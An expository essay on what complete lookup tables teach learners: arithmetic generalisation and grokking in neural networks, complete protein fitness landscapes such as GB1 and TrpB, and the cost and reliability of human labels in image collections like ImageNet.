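In another test, larger networks did worse. Ootani relabelled the digits so that some symbols stood for different digits on the left and right, such as 3 on the left and 7 on the right. This makes no difference to a complete lookup table, which still has 100 cells with one answer each. But with half of the symbols mismatched, 7 of the 12 small networks grokked, compared with 2 of the medium networks and none of the large. Even with a lower learning rate or triple the training time, at most 1 of 12 large networks succeeded.

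Ootani worked alone, with a language model helping to write the code and text, and has published the records of every run. All the networks share one basic design. The main limitation is that Ootani made the networks larger but kept every table at 100 cells, so the study can't show how grokking changes when the list of inputs gets longer.

### From short multiplications to long ones

A complete list for small numbers doesn't give the answers for larger ones. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) listed multiplications of two numbers with up to four digits each, where the product of their digit counts was at most nine. This allowed three digits by three and two by four, but not three by four. They trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on 80% of the roughly 1.8 million products and held out 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

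The trained model was almost always right on held-out products of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Extending the list soon becomes impractical, because there are 81 million products of two four-digit numbers and 8.1 billion of two five-digit numbers.

Dziri and colleagues then trained the model on worked solutions that spelled out every single-digit multiplication and carry. It was again nearly perfect on problems of familiar sizes and failed on larger ones. They also tested whether it would grok if they kept training long after its accuracy had levelled off. That cost $50,000 for the plain answers and $40,000 for the worked solutions, and accuracy on larger products didn't improve. The experiment doesn't rule out that even longer training would have helped.

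The model's wrong answers were often partly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a table of 100 cells gives it. For example, the last digit of 4,327 × 586 is 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. Dziri and colleagues found that models learn such shortcuts, including one that estimates the first digit of the answer from the first digits of the two numbers. The middle digits are harder because they depend on many pairs of digits and on carries from the columns to their right.

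Addition extends to longer numbers more easily than multiplication does. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, got networks trained on five-digit sums to add fifteen-digit numbers by encoding how far apart two digits are instead of their absolute positions. This method failed for multiplication until they added 10 to 50 long examples to the training data. Networks trained mostly on products of five-digit and three-digit numbers could then multiply 35-digit numbers by three-digit ones. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), networks trained on numbers of up to 50 digits could multiply 100-digit numbers by a number of one or three digits. For two long numbers, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) reports a smaller gain, from ten to twelve digits, with limited accuracy.

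*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two networks trained to multiply two four-digit numbers. The one given standard training failed, while the other succeeded after training with intermediate steps that the researchers gradually removed. They found that the successful network had a tree-like arrangement, missing from the failed one, that picks out the right pairs of digits and stores their products for later use. This helps explain how a network can learn to multiply numbers of one fixed length, but it doesn't show that the same network could multiply longer ones.

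In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a state space model trained to multiply numbers of up to 20 digits could then multiply numbers of up to 1,000 digits when it wrote out its steps and called external tools. A state space model reads its input piece by piece and keeps a summary of fixed size. Transformers, the type of network most language models use, usually didn't generalise to numbers as long.

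### Two hundred cases and a rule

People add long numbers column by column, starting on the right. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 from the column before. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and a small table can list the digit to write and the carry to pass on for each of them. To add 478 and 256:

1. The table gives 4, carry 1, for the digits 8 and 6 with no carry.
2. It gives 3, carry 1, for 7 and 5 with a carry of 1.
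3. It gives 7, carry 0, for 4 and 2 with a carry of 1.

The sum is 734. A full table for two three-digit numbers would have a million entries, and one for two twenty-digit numbers would have 10^40, but the 200 cases cover both. The carry never exceeds 1, because 9 + 9 + 1 is 19, so longer numbers never produce a new case. All the generalisation comes from the rule of moving one column left and using the 200-case table again.

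Multiplying a long number by a single digit works the same way with 900 cases, because each step combines two digits and a carry from 0 to 8. Networks may learn something similar. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks this task into steps such as calculating a carry, and reports that a network learned each digit of the answer more or less separately.

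To multiply two long numbers, a program must also add up many partial products. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) breaks the calculation into small local steps. The numbers are written in binary, and a grid has a cell for each pair of bits, one from each number. A cell holds 1 if both bits are 1. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four cells hold 1. Cells on the same diagonal belong to the same binary place, so the places for 1, 2 and 4 receive 1, 2 and 1. A place can hold only 0 or 1, so the 2 becomes 0 and a 1 carries to the place for 4. That place now has 2, so it also becomes 0 and a 1 carries to the place for 8. The result is 1001, which is 9.

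At each step, the values move one cell along their diagonals towards the first column, where carrying takes place. Wei trained a network with only 321 parameters to predict one such step, using grids for numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The network then ran repeatedly until the grid stopped changing, and it was correct in every test, with numbers of up to 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits).

Wei's conclusion that multiplication was never as hard for networks as researchers had thought goes a little too far, because the grid already contains the products of the individual bits and its layout indicates which cells belong together. The layout alone isn't enough, since five other networks given the same grid learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat the step many times.

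Wei tested only 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths, a negligible share of the possible pairs. A complete check would be possible, because a cell's new value depends only on the 3-by-3 block of cells around it. Under Wei's rules, cells in the first column never hold more than 3 and all others hold 0 or 1, so fewer than 10,000 different blocks can occur, even counting those at the edges of the grid. If the network gave the right value for each block, it would multiply numbers of any length correctly.

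Small tables can also help when nobody knows an exact way to split the task. *Learning and Memorization*, a 2018 paper, describes networks built entirely from lookup tables, each of which reads only a few bits. A table that reads eight bits has only 256 cells, so a new image will usually lead to a cell that training has already filled, whereas one large table for whole images would have no entry for it. On several image tasks, these networks did much better than chance and came closer to the results of standard methods. But unlike the 200 cases of addition, the tables don't guarantee a correct combined answer.

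### Certifying a learner by testing it up to a certain length

A tester who can see only a program's answers can run it on every short input, but the program might still fail on a longer one. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) proves that some learners need testing only up to a certain length. If such a learner is right on every input up to that length, it is also right on every longer input that fits in its memory.

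The proof requires the learner's next action to depend only on which of a finite number of situations it is in. In the addition example, a situation consists of two digits and a stored carry. The learner must not use a digit's position or the number of digits it has read, because these take new values as the input grows. For any learner that does use such a value, He and Wu show that another learner gives the same answers on all training inputs but a different answer on some longer input.

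The argument has four steps:

1. With finitely many situations and finitely many actions, only finitely many rules are possible. An adder that stores one bit between columns has 200 situations and 20 possible actions in each, so there are 20^200, or about 10^260, rules.
2. Every wrong rule fails on some input, so it has a shortest input on which it fails.
3. Because the number of rules is finite, one of these shortest failures is the longest. Its length is the limit for testing.
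4. A rule that passes every test up to this length can't be one of the wrong ones.

This proves that the limit exists but not how large it is. For the one-bit adder, it is at most four columns. Before each column, the adder's stored bit and the true carry can form only four combinations, so in any failure that takes five or more columns, one combination must occur twice. Removing the columns between the two occurrences gives a shorter input with the same error, so the shortest failure can't be that long. Testing the adder on all 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits would therefore show whether it adds numbers of any length correctly.

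The limit grows quickly with memory. Suppose an adder can store ten bits and so has 1,024 possible states. It could use one bit for the carry and the other nine to count columns, add correctly for about 500 columns and then start giving wrong answers. No test on shorter numbers would reveal the fault, and there are 10^1000 pairs of 500-digit numbers. He and Wu prove a general version of this result. They call such a rule a "quus", after the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

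Testers who can read the adder's stored state need only 204,800 checks, one for each combination of the 1,024 states, the two possible carries and the 100 pairs of digits.

He and Wu also trained networks that can search their memory for matching moments but are never given positions. After training on strings of at most five symbols and then receiving a larger memory, these networks reversed strings of a million symbols without error. Binary addition was harder. Inputs of up to nine symbols cover every situation a correct procedure has to handle, but networks trained on inputs of up to ten still learned a quus, a rule that matches addition on the training examples but differs from it elsewhere. Networks trained on inputs of up to twenty symbols got between 99.2% and 100% of sums of two 100-bit numbers exactly right.

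The theorem can't certify these networks in practice. They were trained and tested on random samples, but the theorem requires correct answers on every short input. Each network also carries 256 continuous values from one step to the next. He and Wu added noise during training to push these values towards a few fixed levels, but as ordinary 32-bit numbers they still allow up to 2^8192 states. With that many states, the input length that testers would have to reach could itself be a number with more than 2,000 digits.

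## Protein variants: a short list with costly labels

A program can label a whole arithmetic table instantly, and a chess engine needs a fraction of a second per move. Protein variants are just as easy to list, but each label requires a laboratory measurement. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that lets it do a job, such as binding to another molecule or speeding up a chemical reaction. A variant is a version with one or more amino acids changed. Its label is how well it does the job, which biologists call its fitness. No known formula predicts fitness reliably, so the oracle has to be an experiment.

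Engineers look for fitter variants to make drugs and chemicals. Their usual method is directed evolution, in which they change a protein, test the variants, keep the best one and repeat.

### How many variants there are

A protein with 100 positions has 1,900 possible single changes, because each position can change to any of 19 other amino acids. It has about 1.8 million possible double changes, because there are 4,950 pairs of positions and 19 × 19 = 361 ways to change each pair. It has about 1.1 billion possible triple changes, and if every position can vary, there are 20^100 sequences, or about 10^130.

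Researchers who want a complete table therefore vary only a few positions in the protein. Four positions give 20^4 = 160,000 variants, five give 3.2 million and six give 64 million.

### Measuring a whole pool at once

Laboratories often test variants in plates with 96 small wells, one variant per well, so 160,000 variants would need 1,667 plates. In a pooled experiment, they instead mix all the variants, apply a test that favours the good ones, and sequence the DNA to count each variant before and after the test.

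Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, did this for GB1, a piece of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. They varied four of its 56 positions and attached each protein molecule to the RNA that encodes it, so that the RNA could identify the variant. They then mixed the proteins with beads carrying part of an antibody and washed away whatever didn't stick. If a variant's count is 100 before this step and 300 afterwards, while the original protein's goes from 1,000 to 1,500, the variant's count has tripled and the original's has grown 1.5 times, so the variant's fitness is 3/1.5 = 2.

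Catalysis, the speeding up of a reaction, is harder to test than binding. Johnston, Almhjell and colleagues (2024), in *A combinatorially complete epistatic fitness landscape in an enzyme active site*, measured the same number of variants of TrpB, an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan. They deleted the bacterium *E. coli*'s own genes for making tryptophan and gave each cell one variant of TrpB. Without tryptophan in their food, cells with a better enzyme grow faster. The team grew all the variants together in 50 millilitres of liquid and sequenced samples at several times to calculate each variant's growth rate.

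| | GB1 | TrpB |
|---|---|---|
| Possible variants | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Measured | 149,361 (93.4%) | 159,129 (99.5%) |
| Missing, later estimated by a program | 10,639 | 871 |
| No detectable function | 19.7% of those measured | about 94% |

The last row uses a different test for each protein. For GB1 it counts variants with zero fitness, and for TrpB it counts variants that the experiment couldn't distinguish from a broken enzyme.

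The missing variants of GB1 show how hard it is to complete a list by random sampling when some items are much rarer than others (the coupon collector's problem with unequal probabilities). Wu and colleagues read 89 million DNA sequences from the starting pool, an average of 557 per variant, but discarded every variant that appeared fewer than ten times. Their random DNA mixture had three codes for some amino acids and one for others, so a variant made of four one-code amino acids should be 81 times rarer than one made of four three-code amino acids.

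Before the main experiment, Johnston and colleagues measured nine smaller sets of up to 8,000 variants each, covering 20 positions, to look for four positions that tolerated some changes and affected one another.

### Why single changes don't fill in the table

If each change had the same effect regardless of the others, 76 single changes would determine all 160,000 labels. For example, a change that doubles fitness and one that triples it would together multiply it by six. Biologists call departures from this rule epistasis.

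The amino acid lysine at position 227 of TrpB nearly destroys the activity of the starting enzyme, so an engineer who tested single changes would reject it. But lysine becomes beneficial there after a particular change at position 228, and all ten of the best variants contain it. *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium* gives a similar example from an enzyme that captures carbon dioxide. A set of three changes made the enzyme worse, and so did a fourth change on its own, but all four together improved it.

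A larger but still partial table can mislead too. Earlier studies often allowed only two amino acids at each position, which gives 16 variants for four positions. In such a table, a protein can get stuck when two changes help together but each does harm alone. Wu and colleagues sampled about 20,000 such cases from the full GB1 table and found that in more than 40% of them, a third amino acid at one of the two positions provided a way around.

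The same difficulty affects learned models. *Machine Learning-Driven Simulations of the SARS-CoV‑2 Fitness Landscape from Deep Mutational Scanning* compares models trained on a library of about 100,000 combinations with models trained on smaller libraries that concentrated on single changes. The models trained on combinations predicted new variants much better, including some with far more changes than any in the training data. Part of this advantage may come from having more training data.

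### Scoring a learner against the true best

With a complete table, researchers can test a search method without a laboratory. A program hides all the labels, reveals only those for the variants the method selects, and compares the best variant found with the best in the table. Researchers have used the GB1 table this way since at least 2019, when *Machine learning-assisted directed protein evolution with combinatorial libraries* used it to compare learned models with ordinary directed evolution.

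In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) simulated searches on both tables. Each search began with the labels of 96 random variants. In each of four rounds, they trained a model on the labels collected so far, used it to choose 96 more variants and looked up their labels. Each search therefore used 480 labels, or 0.3% of the table. Its score was the fitness of its best variant divided by the highest fitness in the table. For comparison, the best of 480 randomly chosen variants would rank about 333rd in the table on average.

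Researchers can test only the variants with the highest predicted fitness, or they can also include some whose predictions are uncertain. *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* notes that the top predictions tend to resemble one another, so the model learns little from their labels for the next round. Including uncertain variants guards against this, but forcing each batch to be more varied made little difference in the FolDE tests. Yang and colleagues likewise found that models with more accurate uncertainty estimates didn't necessarily lead to better variants.

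Nearly all the combinations of model and selection rule beat the average result of a greedy walk, a simple form of directed evolution that tries all 19 changes at one position, keeps the best, and moves on to the next. However, a greedy walk needs only 76 new variants to cover four positions, less than a sixth of the number the learner used. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of labels, for example by running six greedy walks from different starting variants and keeping the best result.

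Both tables also suit a learner that can handle interactions between positions. Wu and colleagues chose positions that contained 12 of the 20 strongest helpful pairwise interactions in GB1, and Johnston and colleagues chose theirs after trials that revealed interactions. Such a learner's advantage may be smaller at positions that affect one another less.

Yang and colleagues then tried their method in the laboratory on five positions of another enzyme. They measured 216 random variants and two batches of 90 chosen by the model, together about 0.01% of the 3.2 million possibilities. The yield of the desired product rose from 12% to 93%, an impressive improvement given that combining the best single changes had failed. But because most variants were never measured, nobody knows how many others would do as well, or whether a greedy walk from another starting point would have found one.

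### When simple methods do as well

Johnston and colleagues simulated a method that needs hardly any learning. It measures the 76 single changes, multiplies their effects to predict every combination, and tests the 96 combinations with the highest predictions. From starting variants with reasonable activity, the method did better on both tables than a greedy walk or combining the best change at each position. When the starting variants could also be inactive, the greedy walk did better on GB1, probably because the effects of single changes on a nearly inactive protein are mostly noise.

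In the opinion paper *Advances in Machine Learning for Directed Evolution*, Wittmann (2026), who had earlier promoted these methods, argues that current fitness predictors are about as useful as linear regression. Linear regression gives each mutation a fixed effect and adds the effects up, so it leads to the same choices as combining the mutations that helped on their own. By this argument, a more complex model helps mainly when mutations interact strongly or when even single mutations are too expensive to test.

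Much recent work tries to reduce the number of labels needed by using protein language models, which learn from millions of natural sequences without fitness measurements. Yang and colleagues found that describing variants with such a model brought little benefit. *Evaluation of the Generalizability of Machine Learning-Assisted Protein Engineering Methods*, a 2025 thesis, also reports that models pretrained on large sequence databases did poorly at predicting fitness. In simulations on 20 proteins, however, FolDE found 23% more variants in the top 10% than the best competing method, mainly because it began with a language model's estimate of how natural each variant was.

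These results may be compatible, because knowing what nature produces helps avoid broken proteins but may not help find the best one. Johnston and colleagues tested a predictor based on natural relatives of TrpB. It was fairly good at separating active from inactive variants, but its scores didn't correlate well with fitness. Lysine at position 227, which all the top variants have, occurs in only about 0.01% of natural sequences.

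### Single changes in all human proteins

A list of single amino-acid changes is short for one protein but long for a whole organism. Humans have roughly 20,000 kinds of protein, each with several hundred positions, so there are around 200 million possible single changes. According to *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation*, one pooled experiment can measure thousands to millions of changes, while language models can predict the effects of changes across all of an organism's proteins.

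Changes to proteins are hard to measure because there are many of them and because different proteins need different tests. TrpB's growth test works because the cell needs tryptophan, but it would not work for a protein that carries oxygen or receives a hormone. Predictions avoid the need for these tests, but the predictor that was fairly good at recognising active TrpB variants did poorly on GB1, which has a less diverse set of natural relatives to learn from. It might do better on single changes, since the GB1 and TrpB tables consist mostly of combinations.

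### Noise in a complete table

Unlike a complete table of sums, a measured table has errors. Chance alone makes a variant's count uncertain by about 32% if it has only ten counts, and by about 4% if it has 557. Wu and colleagues' results had a correlation of 0.97 with those from a library they had built separately for an earlier study. That is very good agreement, but the comparison covered only single and double changes, which make up 1.4% of the table.

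Labels that a program has filled in are less certain still. For GB1, Wu and colleagues fitted a formula with 9,102 coefficients to the measured variants that had some function. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the same measurements used to fit it. The formula can't return a fitness of exactly zero, although about 2,100 of the missing variants should have that label if they resemble the measured ones. Later users may mix the measured and estimated labels. *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens*, for instance, merged them into one file. A learner tested on such a file is graded partly on whether it agrees with another model.

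For TrpB, the main difficulty is telling weak enzymes from inactive ones. Johnston and colleagues included sequences with a genetic stop signal, which cuts the protein short and should leave it useless. They counted a variant as active only if it clearly outgrew these sequences in both runs of the experiment, and 9,783 variants passed. But 1.05% of the sequences with a stop signal passed too. If other inactive variants pass at the same rate, about 1,600 of the "active" variants, or one in six, are false positives.

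Noise can also make a table look more complicated than it is. Johnston and colleagues built an artificial table in which the changes had fixed, independent effects, then added noise like that in their experiment. Without noise, such a table has one peak, a variant that no single change improves. With noise it had 87, all with less than 10% of the maximum fitness. The real TrpB table has 520 peaks, 175 of them higher than any in the artificial table. The interactions between positions are therefore real, but noise may have produced many of the small peaks.

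The highest label in a noisy table is likely to be a little too high, because noise helps decide which of several good variants ranks first. A learner may then lose points for choosing an equally good variant. Johnston and colleagues purified their top-ranked variant and measured its reaction speed directly, and the result roughly matched its rank.

Even an exact measurement would hold only under the experiment's conditions. The fittest TrpB variant in the table is less heat-resistant than the starting enzyme, but this doesn't matter at the temperature where *E. coli* grows. It also does well because the researchers supplied plenty of indole, one of its raw materials. When indole is scarce, a variant with lower fitness in the table works faster.

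### When measuring everything is cheaper

The price of a label depends partly on whether the researcher needs a specific variant. Random changes require only a few primers (short, made-to-order strands of DNA), and two can be enough for an entire directed-evolution project. A chosen variant usually needs its own synthetic gene. Wittmann calculated from May 2026 prices that 14 long primers cost about as much as 11 short genes.

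At those prices, if each variant needed its own gene, the 384 variants that a model chooses in one of Yang and colleagues' simulated searches would cost as much as about 490 primers. Wu and colleagues introduced all the changes for their 160,000 variants with two DNA strands containing random mixtures. Sequencing adds to the cost, but when a pooled test exists and only four positions matter, measuring every variant is probably cheaper than learning which few hundred to measure.

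The number of reads needed to cover every variant grows quickly with more positions. At 100 counts per variant, five positions require 320 million sequence reads for each pool, and six require 6.4 billion. Halving the random counting error takes four times as many reads.

Learning also has the advantage when no pooled test exists. In Yang and colleagues' laboratory project, a machine had to analyse each variant's chemical products separately, and testing every variant would have filled more than 33,000 plates. After initial tests of single changes, the team used six plates, and they estimate that a greedy walk would have taken more time and screening. Their estimate leaves out the price of the 180 synthetic genes, and some of the researchers work for the company that supplied the genes. Wittmann recommends a compromise in which the model chooses the proportions of a random DNA mixture instead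 of individual variants. The laboratory then gets many promising variants for little more than the price of a random library, but can't choose exactly which ones it gets.

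## Photographs: what human labelling costs and what it misses

A single pooled experiment can measure nearly all 160,000 variants of four positions in a protein. The list of possible photographs is far longer. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman calculated in *80 million tiny images* that there are about 10^7400 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels. A person who looked at 30 images a second for a hundred years would see only about 10^11.

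However, nearly all of the possible versions are random static, and the visual world is very regular. Torralba and colleagues therefore hoped that a large enough collection would contain a close match for almost any new picture. A program could label the new picture by copying the labels of the closest stored ones. This method, nearest-neighbour matching, works like ACAS Xu's rounding to the nearest grid point and needs almost no learning.

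### Seventy-nine million tiny pictures

The team chose 32 by 32 pixels because people can still recognise scenes at that size. In a test with 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and forests, people were right more than 80% of the time. Over eight months, a program sent 75,846 English nouns to seven image search engines and kept 79,302,017 different pictures, covering 75,062 of the nouns. Each picture's label was the search word, which was often wrong. In a hand-checked sample, labels were less accurate for pictures lower in the search results, with accuracy levelling off at about 44%.

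To reduce the effect of wrong labels, the program took a vote among the labels of the 80 nearest pictures. It used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, so a vote for "chemist" also counted as a vote for "person". The simplest measure of distance between two pictures was the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. A better version let each pixel shift slightly before the comparison.

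With the full collection, only about a third of pictures had a neighbour with a correlation above 0.8, where 1 means the same pattern of light and colour. Even a correlation of 0.8 isn't very close. On the scale that Torralba and colleagues used, two pictures with that correlation are 0.63 apart, and two with no correlation are 1.41 apart. So for most pictures, the nearest stored one was more than 44% as far away as an unrelated one.

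The method still worked fairly well for common objects. It ranked a picture containing the object above a picture without it 87% of the time for people, 85% for cars and 70% for birds and flowers, where guessing gives 50%. People appear in 23% of the collection. On pictures from a web search, the method found them about as well as a dedicated face detector that used the full-size pictures.

Torralba and colleagues concluded that many categories would need more sophisticated methods, because they would have very few examples however large the collection of pictures. In a hand-labelled sample, people made up 29% of the objects, plants 16%, sky 9% and buildings 5%, and the frequencies then fell roughly as in Zipf's law.

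### From ImageNet to a hundred billion pictures

ImageNet, a project led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also started from WordNet and web searches but had people check the pictures. In the talk *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) reported that it had grown from nothing in July 2008 to 11 million pictures in more than 15,000 categories by April 2010. She also described an experiment on 9 million pictures in 10,000 categories, half for training and half for testing. Accuracy was 6.4%, which is 640 times better than guessing but too low to be useful in practice. Nearest-neighbour matching and a common type of linear classifier swapped rank as the number of categories grew, so tests with few categories could not show which was better with many.

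A yearly competition from 2010 to 2017 used a smaller version with 1,000 categories and, from 2012, 1,281,167 training pictures. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that neural networks became the dominant method after a network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won by a wide margin in 2012. Programs could make five guesses per picture. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) reports that the share of pictures for which all five were wrong fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016.

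Later collections had no human check. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth from ImageNet through collections of 300 million, 3 billion and 10 billion pictures to its own 100 billion, about 78,000 times as many as in the ImageNet competition. The label is now whatever text accompanies the picture on its web page.

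### What a label costs

The cost of human labels follows from a short formula:

cost = pictures × votes per picture × price per vote + checking

*Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) gives unusually complete figures for a repeat of the ImageNet labelling in December 2021. The workers were hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each page showed 48 pictures, and the worker clicked on those that contained a named object. Workers were paid $1.50 for ten pages, or about 0.31 cents per picture. The median worker finished ten pages in nine minutes, or 1.1 seconds per picture, earning $10 an hour.

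The researchers paid $20,304 for 13,536 tasks, and Amazon charged another $4,061. That is 1.9 cents in total for each of the 1.28 million training pictures. They rejected a further 1,145 tasks as careless, for example because the worker had clicked on less than a third of the ImageNet pictures shown. They paid only for accepted tasks, so their figures leave out the work done on rejected ones.

Relabelling is cheap because three quarters of the pictures on each page came from ImageNet and were already likely to be correct. A new collection has to start from search results, which are much less often correct. Li found that on average only 26% of the results for a kind of mammal showed that mammal. The table below combines her figures with the 2021 price, including Amazon's fee, and assumes three votes per picture.

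| Category | Search results that were right | Votes per usable picture | Cost per usable picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenose dolphin | 80% | 3.75 | 1.4 cents |
| Average for mammals | 26% | 11.5 | 4.3 cents |
| Vaquita, a small porpoise | 3% | 100 | 38 cents |
| Fanaloka, a carnivore from Madagascar | 1% | 300 | $1.13 |

A usable picture of a fanaloka therefore costs 80 times as much as one of a dolphin. No budget is enough for some categories, such as the western pipistrel, a bat for which the search returned only 196 pictures.

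Li's original plan was to check 10,000 pictures for each of 40,000 categories, with three votes per picture. One person judging two pictures a second would take 19 years without a break to cast the 1.2 billion votes, or 83 years working eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The same votes would cost about $4.5 million at the 2021 price. Li and Deng credit 49,000 workers from 167 countries with the labelling the project actually did.

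More detailed labels cost more. *Neglected Free Lunch* describes a second project, in which workers marked every kind of object in pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. That took 36 seconds and cost 12 cents per picture. Drawing an outline around one object takes about 80 seconds, which would cost about 27 cents at the same hourly pay and fee. Outlining one object in each ImageNet training picture would cost around $340,000.

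Asking about every category is expensive too. For a later ImageNet task with 400,000 pictures and 200 kinds of object, Li and Deng count 80 million yes/no answers, or about $300,000 at the 2021 price. The team avoided most of these questions by asking general ones first. If a picture contains no animal, nobody needs to ask about cats, dogs or horses.

All of these costs are proportional to pay, so they double at $20 an hour. If a specialist charges $120 an hour and needs a minute per picture, one vote costs $2, about 640 times the price of a Mechanical Turk vote. Three such votes on each ImageNet training picture would cost $7.7 million.

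Wang and colleagues used 100 billion pictures. Collecting three cheap votes on each picture would cost $1.1 billion and take more than 10,000 years of non-stop work, and it would answer only one yes/no question per picture.

### How often people get it wrong

ImageNet collected several votes on each picture because single workers make mistakes. If each worker is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and the majority of five 99.1%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the number of votes depended on the category. Workers might need five votes to agree that a picture shows a Burmese cat, but far fewer to agree that it shows a cat. For each category, at least ten people voted on a first batch of pictures, which showed how much agreement the rest would need.

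The organisers then checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five wrong labels, which gives a precision of 99.7%. With so few errors, the true error rate could be from about 0.1% to 0.8%. In the training set, that would mean between 1,400 and 10,000 wrong labels.

This check was also lenient, because workers only had to confirm that the named object was in the picture. Many photographs show several objects, but ImageNet gives each picture a single label. A program that names the dog in a picture labelled "sofa" is therefore counted as wrong, although no worker made a mistake.

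People do much worse when they have to find the right label themselves. Li and Deng cite a test in which a person chose up to five of the 1,000 categories for each picture and missed the official label 5.1% of the time, compared with 6.8% for a leading network of the time. The person had trouble telling similar breeds and species apart and sometimes didn't know that a category existed. The ImageNet workers had an easier job because they only had to accept or reject a label that a search engine had suggested.

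### When a model does the labelling

Li and Deng say the ImageNet team considered letting programs do part of the labelling but decided against it. They argued that machine-made labels can only be as good as the best algorithms of the time. Those algorithms have improved greatly since, and the savings from using them are tempting.

Suppose a model labels a million pictures and gets 5% of them wrong. Three human votes on every picture would cost about $11,000, but checking only the 100,000 pictures where the model is least certain would cost about $1,100. If those include 60% of its mistakes and people correct them all, 20,000 wrong labels remain, or 2% of the total, all on pictures where the model was more confident. These mistakes probably follow a pattern, such as always mistaking one species for another, and a network trained on the labels will learn to make the same mistakes.

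People who review a model's suggestions may also accept a plausible wrong one. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels, then had Mechanical Turk workers choose between the old label, the algorithm's suggestion, "both" and "neither". At about one cent per answer, the whole check cost $1,623. In one case, the old label was "tick" and the algorithm suggested "scorpion". The animal was a camel spider, so the right answer was "neither", but the workers got it wrong.

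With billions of pictures, people more often use models to choose which ones to keep. Wang and colleagues used CLIP, an earlier network that scores how well a text fits a picture, to select 5 billion pairs of pictures and English texts. A network trained on these pairs did better on standard tests than one trained on 5 billion randomly chosen English pairs, but worse on pictures from a wider range of countries and cultures. A second filter, which they trained on their own web data, also reduced diversity. A filter trained on few pictures of some customs or places can score their correct captions as bad ones, and it then removes the rarest pictures first.

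### Why rare pictures have to be memorised

Every label covers many subtypes. "Bird" includes close-ups of robins, distant gulls against the sky and owls half hidden by leaves. Feldman explains memorisation by assuming that a few subtypes are common and many are rare, and that a learner often can't label a subtype correctly until it has seen an example.

In a training set of 50,000 pictures, a subtype that makes up one in 50,000 pictures overall has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once. Memorising that example is useful, because about one future picture in 50,000 will be of the same subtype. A freak picture, of a subtype that makes up one in 5 million, has only a 1% chance of appearing, and memorising it gains almost nothing. Both appear in the training set as single pictures unlike any other, so a learner that ignores the freak pictures also ignores useful rare ones.

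Feldman calculates the loss for 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the 50,000 training pictures are then the only example of their subtype. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error, or about one mistake per 106,000 future pictures. With ten equally common labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that fits none of these pictures has an error about 7 percentage points higher. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of new pictures belong to unseen subtypes, and a guess among ten labels is wrong nine times out of ten, which gives nearly the same 15%.

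The same reasoning can apply to wrong labels. A learner should fit the label of a picture that is the only one of its subtype, because that label is the best available guess, even though a few such labels are wrong. When the subtype has many other examples, they reveal the mistake, and memorising the wrong label can only do harm. Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, reports that memorising wrong labels considerably reduces accuracy in typical deep-learning settings. This is consistent with Feldman, because artificial label errors in experiments usually affect common pictures as well as rare ones.

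Networks can memorise. Feldman cites an experiment in which researchers replaced all the labels on ImageNet's training pictures with random ones, and a network learned to reproduce over 90% of them. Random labels have no pattern, so the network must have memorised them.

Researchers can test whether memorisation helps on real labels by preventing it. Differentially private training, a method for protecting personal data, limits how much any single example can influence the network. Feldman compares published results for the same networks with and without this limit. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 98% with the limit and 99.2% without it. On photographs of house numbers, it was 82.7% with the limit and 92.8% without it. In both cases, the networks trained with the limit made about two and a half times as many mistakes. Part of the difference may come from the random noise that private training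 also adds, which makes learning harder in general.

Harutyunyan measured how much a trained network depends on each picture. In one test, the label "pet" covered many dogs and few cats, and the cat pictures were more informative on average. The theory predicts this, because fewer similar pictures can make up for a missing cat picture than for a missing dog picture.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures

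Held-out ImageNet pictures come from the same searches and voting as the training pictures, so they share the same biases from photographers and search engines. Two other tests use newly collected pictures. A team led by Benjamin Recht built the first by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. The second, ObjectNet, contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its back, and from unusual angles and in unusual places.

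*Neglected Free Lunch* gives results for DeiT-B, a widely used network, trained on ImageNet. The last column shows how the results changed when the network also learned where workers had clicked on each picture.

| Test | Accuracy | Change with click positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 81.6% | +0.9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 70.3% | +1.6 |
| ObjectNet | 31.7% | +3.3 |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 33.0% | +2.5 |

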